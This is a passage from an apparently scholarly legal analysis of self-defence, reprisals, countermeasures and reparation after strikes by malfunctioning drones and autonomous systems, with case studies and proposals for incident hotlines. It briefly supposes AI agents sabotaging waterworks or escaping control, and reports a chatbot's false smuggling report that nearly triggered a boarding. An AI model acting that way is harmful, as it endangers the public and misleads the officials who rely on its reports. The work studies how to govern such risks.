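Roberto Ago wrote that the object of self-defence must be "repelling an attack and preventing it from succeeding, and nothing else". Force that punishes an attacker after the danger has passed is an armed *reprisal*, which is unlawful. In 1964 the Security Council condemned reprisals after British aircraft bombed a fort in Yemen, although Britain had called the raid self-defence. The General Assembly declared in 1970 that states have a duty to refrain from armed reprisals.

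In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the Court found the American measures unnecessary partly because they took effect several months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebel offensive they were meant to counter.

Yoram Dinstein held the minority view that a state may use force after an attack if its motive is to deter further attacks. Even if he was right, his view fits machine errors badly, because force cannot deter a software fault, though it might make a government more careful about what it deploys.

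Whether a raid is self-defence or a reprisal depends on what the other state is about to do. After a neighbour's overnight drone attack, bombing the drone base the next morning may be self-defence if the crews there are preparing another launch. If the neighbour has grounded the drones, the raid is a reprisal, however many people the attack killed.

### While the strike is still under way

If two more drones have crossed the border and are flying towards a second radar station, the struck state may shoot them down. Roscini cites Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, who see an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate during an attack.

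That presumption makes most sense when people have decided to attack and mean to continue. In an unintended engagement, the neighbour's duty officer may want to stop the drones as much as the struck state does, and may be able to do so with one command. Roscini notes that states generally expect a victim to demand an end to the attack before using force, unless the demand would be pointless. Here the struck state can do both at once, since one officer can telephone while another fires at the drones. But it would be a mistake to bomb the drones' control station in those first minutes, because that may be the only place they can be recalled from.

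Force can be unnecessary even while a cyberattack is under way. O'Meara argues that a state may not use force against a cyberattack if firewalls, patches or other passive defences would reliably stop it. If an AI agent is shutting down the pumps at a waterworks, but the staff can disconnect the network and run the pumps by hand, the government does not need to destroy a server abroad.

### After a malfunction and a shutdown

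Now suppose there are no more drones in the air. The neighbour calls within an hour, says that the software misclassified the radar station, and grounds every drone of that type. The armed attack still happened, and the struck state can claim reparation for the four deaths. But there is no attack left to repel, so the struck state normally has no right to use force.

The shutdown matters more than the neighbour's explanation in deciding whether force is necessary. If the neighbour has stopped for good, force is unnecessary even if it is lying about the malfunction. But more people may die if it keeps flying drones with the same fault, even if its explanation is true. A lie is still relevant because a government that ordered one strike and denied it is more likely to order another.

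Anderson and Wittes (2022), in *What If the Przewodów Tragedy Had Been Caused by a Russian Missile?*, considered a similar problem after a missile killed two people in a Polish village. They concluded that even an accidental strike would have obliged Russia to make full reparation and give credible assurances that it would not happen again. They also thought Russia's record of misrepresenting such incidents had made its denials largely useless. Whether an assurance is enough can therefore depend on the record of the government giving it.

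The attacked state can ask its neighbour to ground every drone of the type and say what the last human command was, both to establish the facts and to test the claim of an accident. That claim is more credible if the neighbour also volunteers the last position and remaining fuel of any drone it cannot contact, and does not exploit the damage. If its aircraft start using the gap in radar coverage, the claim becomes much harder to believe.

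A shutdown may also be incomplete. If 37 of the neighbour's 40 drones land and the other three are out of contact and have nine hours of fuel left, the struck state may shoot down any of the three that comes towards it, but it may not bomb the 37 on the ground.

Leys points out that governments sometimes blame an attack on a fault because this lets them avoid a war without looking weak. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump found it hard to believe the act was intentional and suggested someone "loose and stupid" was responsible. A government can accept such an explanation in public and still keep its air defences on alert.

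But if this is the third "malfunction" in a month, and the neighbour resumed flights within days of the first two, the struck state can reasonably conclude that another promise will not protect it.

### When nobody knows whether it will recur

Scholars generally accept that a state may use force after an attack if the attack was part of a campaign and force would prevent the next strike. Olivier Corten requires the response to be aimed at behaviour that is "still current", even if the effects of the last attack are over. The hardest case is a strike that has ended with nothing following it, because one strike by one drone does not show whether there is a campaign.

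Waiting may help distinguish a campaign from an isolated fault. Suppose the adviser initially thinks the two are equally likely. If a campaign would produce a new strike on half of all days, and an isolated fault would produce none, three quiet days reduce the probability of a campaign from 50% to about 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, and an enemy may pause deliberately. Still, a government that bombs on the first morning gives up evidence that is easy to collect.

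Waiting is dangerous if the destroyed radar was the state's only means of seeing the next attack. The state should replace it as quickly as possible, for instance with an ally's surveillance aircraft, and demand that the neighbour ground its drones by a stated time. If the neighbour refuses and keeps launching them towards the border, the argument that peaceful means will fail becomes much stronger. In the Polish case, one day was enough to establish that the missile officials had first described as Russian-made was most likely a Ukrainian air-defence missile.

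O'Meara treats identifying the attacker as part of necessity, because force must be directed at the source of the attack. A state struck by a drone cannot do this if it does not know who launched it. He adds that this is a problem for automated cyber defences that go beyond passive protection. Such a system may counterattack before anyone has established whose computers it is hitting.

### How much force the defence requires

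On one reading, proportionality compares the harm on each side. The Court gave this reading some support in Oil Platforms, when it called the destruction of the Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft disproportionate to the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*.

Most scholars, including Roscini, instead compare the force with its defensive purpose. Otherwise a small state might be barred from using the only means that would stop an attack. The amount of harm is still a useful warning that the purpose may have changed from defence to punishment.

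The purpose-based test can limit force as well as permit more of it. A state that lost four technicians in a drone strike is not entitled to kill four soldiers in a barracks that had nothing to do with the drone. But during a continuing campaign, it might be allowed to destroy 30 armed drones on the ground even though the previous strike involved only one. Ago argued that a state suffering a series of attacks may answer with one much larger action if that will stop them.

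Lawyers also disagree about whether the limit still applies once fighting has become a war. Leys follows Dinstein, who found no support in state practice for constantly reassessing proportionality during a war. Roscini and O'Meara apply necessity and proportionality until the fighting ends. Their view is better, as a case of machine error shows. If both governments learn on the third day that a software fault started the fighting, Dinstein's approach could let the state that was struck carry on to total victory, while under Roscini and O'Meara's it must reconsider whether it still needs force at all.

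That reassessment is useless if the state's own weapons cannot receive the result. Leys proposes using a low-bandwidth backup radio link to send an isolated weapon a simple signal indicating whether hostilities were continuing. He also suggests weapons that switch themselves off after a set time without contact.

### Which targets the state may hit

The table assumes that the first strike was an armed attack and that the struck state knows who launched it.

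| Target | Strike still under way | Malfunction admitted and fleet shut down | Unclear whether it will recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Yes | Only a system still at large and approaching | If it approaches |
| Its launch or control site | If hitting it would stop further strikes | No | Only with good evidence of another launch |
| The data centre running it | Only if the attack depends on it and nothing milder would work | No | Very hard to justify |
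| The wider armed forces | Only against a large campaign | No | No |

Destroying an uncrewed attacker usually harms nobody, so proportionality rarely prevents it. Proportionality can rule out force when the thing under attack is also uncrewed and can be saved only by firing at people. Leys imagines a swarm of drones on a disputed border that detects a missile battery about to destroy 5 to 10% of them. He would let the swarm take evasive action but not fire until the missile had detonated, unless human lives were at risk.

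This is a sensible rule for programming swarms because it reduces mistaken first shots and leaves better evidence of an attack. It goes too far as a statement of existing law, because losing uncrewed equipment can put people in danger later, for instance if the swarm was guarding a town.

The **launch or control site** is the natural target if more drones are about to leave it. Any deaths among its crew then count in the assessment, along with any harm to civilians and neighbouring states. The site's distance from the original attack also matters. In the Congo's case against Uganda, the Court doubted that Uganda needed to seize airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from its border to answer cross-border raids. Britain mostly avoided attacking the Argentine mainland when it retook the Falkland Islands in 1982.

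The office that writes an autonomous system's target profiles may be in a distant capital, and bombing it would not stop drones that already carry those profiles. If hitting a nearby launch site would end the attack, the state under attack does not need to hit the capital.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and the centres there had not returned to normal eleven days later. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, there was no public evidence that any military was using them.

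That article concerns the law on conduct during war. Under that law, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. An Amazon data centre would not qualify just because the company has contracts with an army or because a military AI model was once trained there.

Self-defence also requires that hitting the centre helps to stop the armed attack. Hitting a centre would not have stopped the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, because the drone carried its targeting software on board. The case for a strike is stronger if the centre is directing a swarm minute by minute, but even then the operator may be able to move the work to another centre. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary by the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that such backups do not affect whether a centre offers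 a military advantage in war. They do affect necessity, because a strike that interrupts the attack for two minutes does little to stop it.

UNIDIR also points out that the servers an army relies on may be in a neutral country. Bombing them could bring that country into the war, even though it has attacked nobody. The struck state should first ask the host government or the cloud company to cut off the attacker. This is a realistic request, since Microsoft cut an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some of its cloud services in 2025. A targeted cyber operation might also do less harm than a bomb. But O'Meara argues that a worm that copies itself into other people's computers would not be a lawful substitute, because the defender cannot confine it to the source of the attack.

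A single drone strike cannot justify a campaign against the attacking state's navy or air force. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice considered the whole American operation, including its attacks on Iranian frigates, rather than the attacks on the platforms alone. Strikes far from the front can be a proportionate response to a full invasion, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many scholars doubt that overthrowing the attacker's government could ever be proportionate.

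### From sonar to missiles

In Ashley Deeks's third scenario, State B's underwater vehicles sink State A's just outside A's territorial sea, and no one is aboard any of the vehicles. The scenario shows how force can cease to be necessary when machines respond only to each other.

1. **Sonar.** When A's vehicles study B's with sonar, neither state has a right of self-defence. The sonar may be unwelcome, but nothing violent has happened.
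2. **Jamming.** B's jamming costs A information but no equipment. Jamming can precede an attack, so A has reason to be careful, but here it is an obvious reaction to the sonar and weak evidence that missiles will follow. A still has no right to use force.
3. **Warning shots.** The US Navy's 2022 handbook says that warning shots are not a use of force, though other states may disagree. Deeks thinks that B could perhaps reasonably have treated underwater shots in international waters as a hostile act. This is the first point at which either state has an arguable right of self-defence, and it belongs to B.
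4. **Missiles.** If B had no right of self-defence, sinking A's vehicles was an unlawful use of force, and A may have suffered an armed attack. A's right would begin when B launched its missiles, which A's vehicles could then have tried to intercept.

B's claim at the third step is weak because nothing had been hit and nobody was in danger. B's vehicles could probably have moved away or waited to see whether A fired at them directly. Even if some force was necessary, B would have to explain why it sank every vehicle, including any that had not fired.

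If B was defending itself lawfully, A has no right of self-defence against it. If B was not, A has that right, but only for a short time. Once A's vehicles are gone and B's have stopped firing, A has no attack left to repel unless B threatens something else, such as a ferry or another patrol. Without such a threat, A would be left with a claim for its lost equipment.

Deeks says A should have used other warnings before firing. B could have instructed its vehicles to fire only after a hit. Either change would probably have prevented the sinking, and both could have been made before the vehicles went to sea.

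### Whether AI should judge necessity and proportionality

It is easy to program a system to fire a warning shot if it is jammed, but much harder to program it to use force only when no reasonable alternative exists. This difficulty is Roscini's main doubt about letting AI make the decision.

He does think software could help by estimating whether an attack is likely to recur, comparing the probable results of sanctions and force, or predicting the damage from a particular bomb. He compares forecasts of recurrence to the programs that American courts use in bail decisions to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

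Proportionality requires someone to weigh unlike things, such as the need to stop an attack and the deaths that stopping it will cause. Roscini doubts that programmers can turn ideas like "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. Part of his case is out of date, because he relies on a 2019 ICRC paper for the claim that AI systems cannot reason abstractly. Current models can discuss whether an alternative was reasonable, and often do it well.

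The remaining problem is checking their answers. Developers can train a bail program on thousands of defendants, because the authorities later find out which of those they released offended again. Relatively few armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and their circumstances differ greatly. If a state bombs its neighbour, it never learns whether another day of diplomacy would have worked. Courts have ruled on necessity in only a handful of cases, so there is no large set of correct answers for testing the software.

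Keeping a person in charge may not help if that person just approves what the software recommends. Roscini cites reports about Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It reportedly produced 10% false positives in tests, and the military used it with limited human supervision. Choosing individual targets is a different task from judging necessity, but the example shows that an army under pressure may accept a known error rate to act faster.

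Roscini would let AI advise, but act only if a person can interrupt it when an error appears or peaceful means become available. That seems right for a decision to bomb a drone base, which can nearly always wait for a person, but not for a ship's defences against an incoming missile.

He also points out that a state must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available to it, and that better software makes more information available. If a government's own analysis system classifies the radar strike as a probable malfunction, the minister cannot ignore the result and later claim not to have known.

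### Reporting to the Security Council

Article 51 requires states to report immediately to the Security Council any measures they take in self-defence. The state's ambassador in New York writes to the Council's president, and the UN circulates the letter. Governments interpret "immediately" loosely. The United States bombed Iran on 22 June 2025, and its letter is dated 27 June.

Under customary law, a late or missing report to the Security Council does not by itself make the use of force unlawful. But the International Court of Justice said in Nicaragua's case against the United States that the absence of a report may indicate that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. In the later case brought by the Congo, the Court noted that Uganda had not reported either. A state that leaves a cyber operation unreported to keep it secret therefore weakens any later claim of self-defence.

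The adviser should draft the letter on the basis that the attack may have been a malfunction. It should set out the known facts, the evidence of who launched the drone, the alternatives the government considered and the targets it hit. If the government's own defences fired automatically, the letter should include that. If the government calls the strike deliberate on the first day, it may find it politically difficult to stop using force when the evidence points to a fault.

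Reporting also gives the Council a chance to act, although Roscini argues that only effective Council measures suspend the right of self-defence. A resolution urging restraint would not be enough if the drone attacks continued. A resolution that led to inspectors confirming that the drones were grounded probably would be enough, and the struck state would then have to be able to switch off any automatic response of its own.

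The neighbour can also write to the Council. If it admits the malfunction in the letter and promises to keep the drones grounded, every UN member can see the promise, and breaking it will have worse consequences for the neighbour than breaking one made by telephone.

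## Responding without force and settling the incident

The neighbour has told the Security Council that its drone malfunctioned, and it has grounded the others. Bombing the drone base would now be a reprisal. The drone killed four technicians and ruined a radar station, and the struck state has only a promise that the fault will not recur. It can demand that the neighbour guarantee its safety and make reparation for the damage, and it has several lawful ways to press these demands if the neighbour refuses.

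### Demands to stop and to guarantee

Under Article 30 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state must stop a wrongful act that is continuing. An explosion is over at once, so the neighbour may answer that there is nothing to stop. But under the International Law Commission's commentary, the duty also covers a state that has broken a rule several times and may do so again. After a second strike by the same type of drone, the injured state could much more easily demand, as a legal duty, that the neighbour ground the fleet.

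After a single strike, the state that was attacked relies on the second half of Article 30, which requires assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require". An assurance is usually a verbal promise, while a guarantee involves preventive measures. When crowds repeatedly attacked the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson replied that "expressions of regret and compensation are no substitute for adequate protection".

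The neighbour can probably insist on choosing how to prevent another attack. In LaGrand, American authorities had arrested Germans without telling them of their right to consular help, and the International Court of Justice accepted an American commitment to specific reforms as a sufficient general assurance of non-repetition. The adviser should therefore ask for a result that the struck state can check on its own radar, such as no armed drones within 20 kilometres of the border, and let the neighbour decide how to change its software.

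Other governments can make the same demands, because every state owes all the others a duty not to use force. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, 40 countries signed a statement rejecting Russia's violation of the UN Charter, though Völkerrechtsblog notes that no immediate sanctions followed.

### Retorsion and countermeasures

*Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after a cyber operation against Albanian government systems. A state can use retorsion without proving who was legally responsible.

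*Countermeasures* would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's wrong. Suppose a treaty lets the neighbour's boats fish in the struck state's waters. Shutting them out breaks the treaty, so the struck state has to justify it as a countermeasure. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, sets out the conditions:

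- The neighbour must already have committed a wrongful act against the state that takes the countermeasure.
- The aim must be to make the neighbour stop or make reparation. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- The struck state must first call on the neighbour to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if it has to protect its rights urgently.
- The harm must be commensurate with the injury.
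- The measure must end once the neighbour complies, and the state should be able to reverse it as far as possible.
- It must not breach the ban on force, basic human rights or humanitarian law.

The fishing ban does well on most of these, since the struck state can reopen its waters in a day. Proportionality does not require equal losses, but a ban that costs the neighbour €25 million a month over a €50 million claim would become hard to defend if it lasted a year.

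The first condition, a prior wrongful act, may not be met after an accident. If the neighbour has a good plea of force majeure, its conduct was not wrongful and the ban breaches the treaty. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so the ban is also a breach if a third state had hijacked the drone. A government that is still unsure should keep to retorsion.

A minority of the Tallinn Manual's experts share Judge Simma's view that a state may answer smaller attacks with limited force. Their concern is fair, since suspending treaties may not stop a series of small strikes. But countermeasures are meant to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, which bombing a hangar is not. After a machine error, forcible countermeasures would also answer an unintended use of force with a deliberate one, giving the other state a real grievance. The majority's rule against forcible countermeasures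 seems right for these cases, especially as a state can still shoot down whatever crosses its border.

### The plea of necessity

Countermeasures do not help a victim that cannot identify its attacker. Suppose an AI agent of unknown ownership is changing the chemical doses at a city's waterworks from a server in a country whose officials are not responding. Disabling the server would normally violate that country's sovereignty.

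Article 25 excuses such a breach if it is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. This *plea of necessity* is separate from the necessity condition in self-defence. It does not require anyone to have committed a wrong, so the city's government need not know who released the agent.

The plea of necessity fails if the staff can run the waterworks by hand, because disabling the server is then not the only way to avert the peril. The government may act despite some uncertainty, but the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril, and the government is not the sole judge of whether it does. The plea also fails if disabling the server would seriously impair an essential interest of the host country, as it may if the server also holds a hospital's records.

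A state also cannot rely on the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger. A government whose own agent had escaped could not use it, but one whose waterworks had missed a software update probably could, because an incidental contribution does not count.

Necessity is a poor legal basis for bombing a server. The International Law Commission did not intend Article 25 to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate, and France has stated that measures taken out of necessity must be peaceful. The Tallinn Manual experts could not agree on whether necessity can justify the use of force.

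### Automated replies in networks

A network intruder can do damage before any official can respond, so it is tempting to let software reply. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack, so most replies have to rest on these lesser measures. The software must meet different requirements for each measure.

| Reply | What the software would have to get right |
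|---|---|
| Retorsion, such as slowing the intruder down inside one's own network | That the reply breaks no rule |
| Countermeasure, such as disabling the server behind the intrusion | Which state is responsible, whether it broke a rule, whether it has had the chance to stop, how much harm is commensurate, and when to end the measure |
| Necessity, such as disabling a server whose user is unknown | Whether an essential interest is in grave and imminent peril, whether anything lawful would work, and whether another state's essential interests would suffer |

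Stroppa concludes that software cannot yet make the judgments in the second and third rows. She wrote when the more autonomous tools were only starting to leave the experimental stage, and current agents would be much better at understanding activity on a network. But better software removes only some of the difficulty, because the evidence that ties a group of hackers to a ministry is rarely on the network they attacked.

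The demand to stop is another obstacle. A program could send one and strike back five seconds later, but no government can comply in that time. In Stroppa's view, urgency lets a state skip notice and negotiation, but not the demand to stop. A state also has to judge urgency in the circumstances of each case, and a standing order to hack back makes that judgment in advance.

A wrong guess is costly, because a state whose automatic reply disables a machine in an innocent country becomes the wrongdoer itself.

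Stroppa would therefore let software act alone only where the reply is clearly lawful. It could send warnings, slow the intruder down or lure it into a decoy system where the defenders can watch it. She also suggests that a program might open a way into the adversary's network and leave officials to decide whether to use it. That is risky because some governments regard unauthorised entry alone as a violation of sovereignty.

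### What the deploying state owes

A state responsible for a wrongful strike owes full reparation, which can combine *restitution* (restoring what was there before), *compensation* (money for the damage) and *satisfaction* (such as a formal apology). Restitution cannot bring back the four technicians, but the neighbour would owe compensation for their deaths and for the station, probably including the cost of surveillance flights while engineers rebuild it. The neighbour should also acknowledge what it did.

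Where two states contributed to the damage, for instance when one launched a drone and the other jammed it, they may have to share the cost. Australia, which had administered Nauru on behalf of three governments, paid the full amount Nauru had claimed for damage to its phosphate lands, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute. The treaty on damage from space objects has a neater rule for a collision that injures a third state. The victim may claim the full amount from either launching state, and the two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if the degree of fault can't be established. A similar rule would suit cases involving jammed drones well.

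Compensation is harder to settle when the law excuses the strike. Article 27(b) provides that relying on an excuse leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". The commentary explains that, without this possibility, a state could shift the cost of defending its own interests on to an innocent one. When Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, it acknowledged that the plea would not free it from compensating its partner.

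As a matter of fairness, there is a strong argument that the navy whose underwater vehicles mistook two passing warships for attackers and sank them should pay for the loss, even if it tested the vehicles carefully and the error was reasonable. The navy used the vehicles for its own benefit, and the ships they sank belonged to someone else.

Article 27(b) of the Articles on State Responsibility is a weak legal basis for compensation because it does not settle the question and creates no duty to pay. The commentary leaves it to the states concerned to agree on whether anything is due and how much. The clause also applies only to the excuses listed in the Articles, which do not include reasonable mistake. If the UN Charter tolerates such mistakes, there may be no breach to excuse, and the clause would apply only by analogy. The clause also covers only "material loss", which is narrower than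 the damage a wrongdoer must repair.

The adviser should still make the claim, because a government can pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did over Iran Air 655. A treaty requiring states to pay for their autonomous weapons' errors regardless of fault would be better, since it would remove one reason for a government to deny what happened.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called it an accident and soon promised compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ask $75 Million for Stark Attack*.

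A joint investigation could not even agree on where the ship had been. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Americans placed it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside a war zone Iran had declared, while the Iraqis placed it 20 to 25 miles further east, inside the zone. The pilot had been sure that his target was inside and therefore Iranian or helping Iran. An autonomous weapon with the same navigation fault, told to attack any ship in that area, would have fired too.

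The United States accepted that Iraq's attack on the USS Stark was an accident and claimed $29.6 million for the families of the dead. About a year later Iraq offered $27.3 million, which American officials described as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq to Pay $27.1 Million to 37 Stark Victims’ Kin*. Iraq had not discussed a further $82.9 million for repairing the ship, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *IRAQ AGREES TO PAY US FAMILIES FOR USS STARK CASUALTIES*. The families received 92% of their claim, but the deal covered only about a quarter of the combined $112.5 million.

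The attack ended after two missiles and Iraq admitted to it, which helped prevent a war. The United States was also leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq war, so it had good reason to believe Iraq's explanation. The money came far too late to have contributed.

### The BrahMos launch, 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It hurt nobody. Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, 2022). Pakistan's air force had detected the missile at 6:43 pm while it was still over India, according to the military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022).

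Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires the next day. India admitted the launch only on 11 March, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". That account was incomplete, because an Indian inquiry found in August that three air force officers had departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed them. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that Pakistan rejected the finding and demanded a joint investigation. No public record shows that India paid anything.

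Pakistan held back on the first evening, two days before India's admission, so the admission cannot explain its restraint. The missile carried no warhead and landed harmlessly, which gave Pakistan little reason to retaliate. India's account later changed, which shows why an early statement should describe the cause as provisional.

### Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a Russian barrage against Ukraine, a missile killed two workers at a grain-drying facility in Przewodów, six kilometres inside Poland. The next day President Andrzej Duda called it an "unfortunate accident" and said a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused it, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Duda held Russia ultimately responsible because it had launched the barrage, but said Poland could not treat the event as an attack on itself.

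Ukraine denied that the missile was its own. Polish investigators concluded in 2023 that Ukraine had fired two S-300 missiles, one of which hit its target while the other flew on into Poland and failed to self-destruct, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*. Poland's justice minister complained that Ukraine had not cooperated. A Ukrainian official replied that the findings were not final and that "in any case, we are not to blame", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine does not consider investigation into Przewodów missile crash complete* (2023).

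Poland later suspended its investigation. A Polish far-right party wanted Ukraine to pay compensation, but there is no public record of any payment. This time Ukraine, which had probably fired the missile, admitted nothing. Poland calmed matters by publishing what it knew within a day, with support from the United States and NATO. It also did not want to quarrel with Ukraine, which it was helping to resist Russia. The victims' families did worse than those of the *Stark*'s crew, because Ukraine's denial left them nobody to claim from.

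### Whether this would work at machine speed

In all three cases the strike ended by itself, and people decided how to respond and could take a day over it. People can still make that decision when defences are automated, but an explanation can calm a crisis only if the automatic response is limited to the incoming weapon. If Pakistan's defences had automatically tried to shoot down the BrahMos, the two governments could have had the same conversation afterwards. If Pakistan had also set them to fire at the launch site, they would have done so two days before India explained itself.

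A software fault is also less likely to end by itself. If a faulty program launches another drone every ten minutes, and the two governments take two hours to find someone who can ground the fleet, there will be twelve more strikes in that time. An apology would not stop them, so the first call has to reach a duty officer who has the authority and the means to switch the system off.

### Arrangements made in advance

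An uncrewed vessel could broadcast which state operates it and how to reach the officer in charge. Such *identification signals* would help most in peacetime, because in war they would reveal the vessel's position and an enemy could copy them. They also work only if the other side pays attention. Iran Air 655, for example, was transmitting a civilian code when the *Vincennes* shot it down.

Agreed rules of behaviour would do more to prevent such incidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other's passing ships, and their navies met regularly to review incidents. The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states adopt a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could have prevented the encounter in which two navies' underwater vehicles escalated from sonar to missiles,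 because the two governments would have agreed beforehand that sonar is not hostile and that a jammed vehicle should withdraw. Each government could see how the other's vehicles behaved, even though neither could easily inspect the other's code.

The United States and China could discuss this under their existing maritime agreement. Their militaries met under it in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Adding uncrewed vessels to those rules would be an obvious next step.

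The two governments have also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, connects this to a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September, citing four sources. In spring 2026 an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it was not credible. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

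Talks between the two governments opened two days after the CNN story, though neither government has linked the two events. The White House published the outcome late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two texts side by side, and their wording is almost identical. The two countries said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

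It is unclear which incidents the US-China channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. That would cover an escaped software agent, but perhaps not a patrol drone that fires across a border.

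A telephone line would not necessarily have prevented the near miss either. The Americans did not know that they had made a mistake, so they had no incident to report. They would have had to ask China about the cargo before boarding the ship, and a government that suspects smuggling is unlikely to do that. The senior analyst was the better safeguard. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. That seems right, because officials who have used the line for small errors are more likely to use it, and to believe what they hear, after a large one.

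Such an agreement should also provide that a first warning is not an admission of responsibility, because a government whose drone has just hit a foreign radar station will consult its lawyers before it says anything. India took two days to comment even though its missile had hurt nobody.
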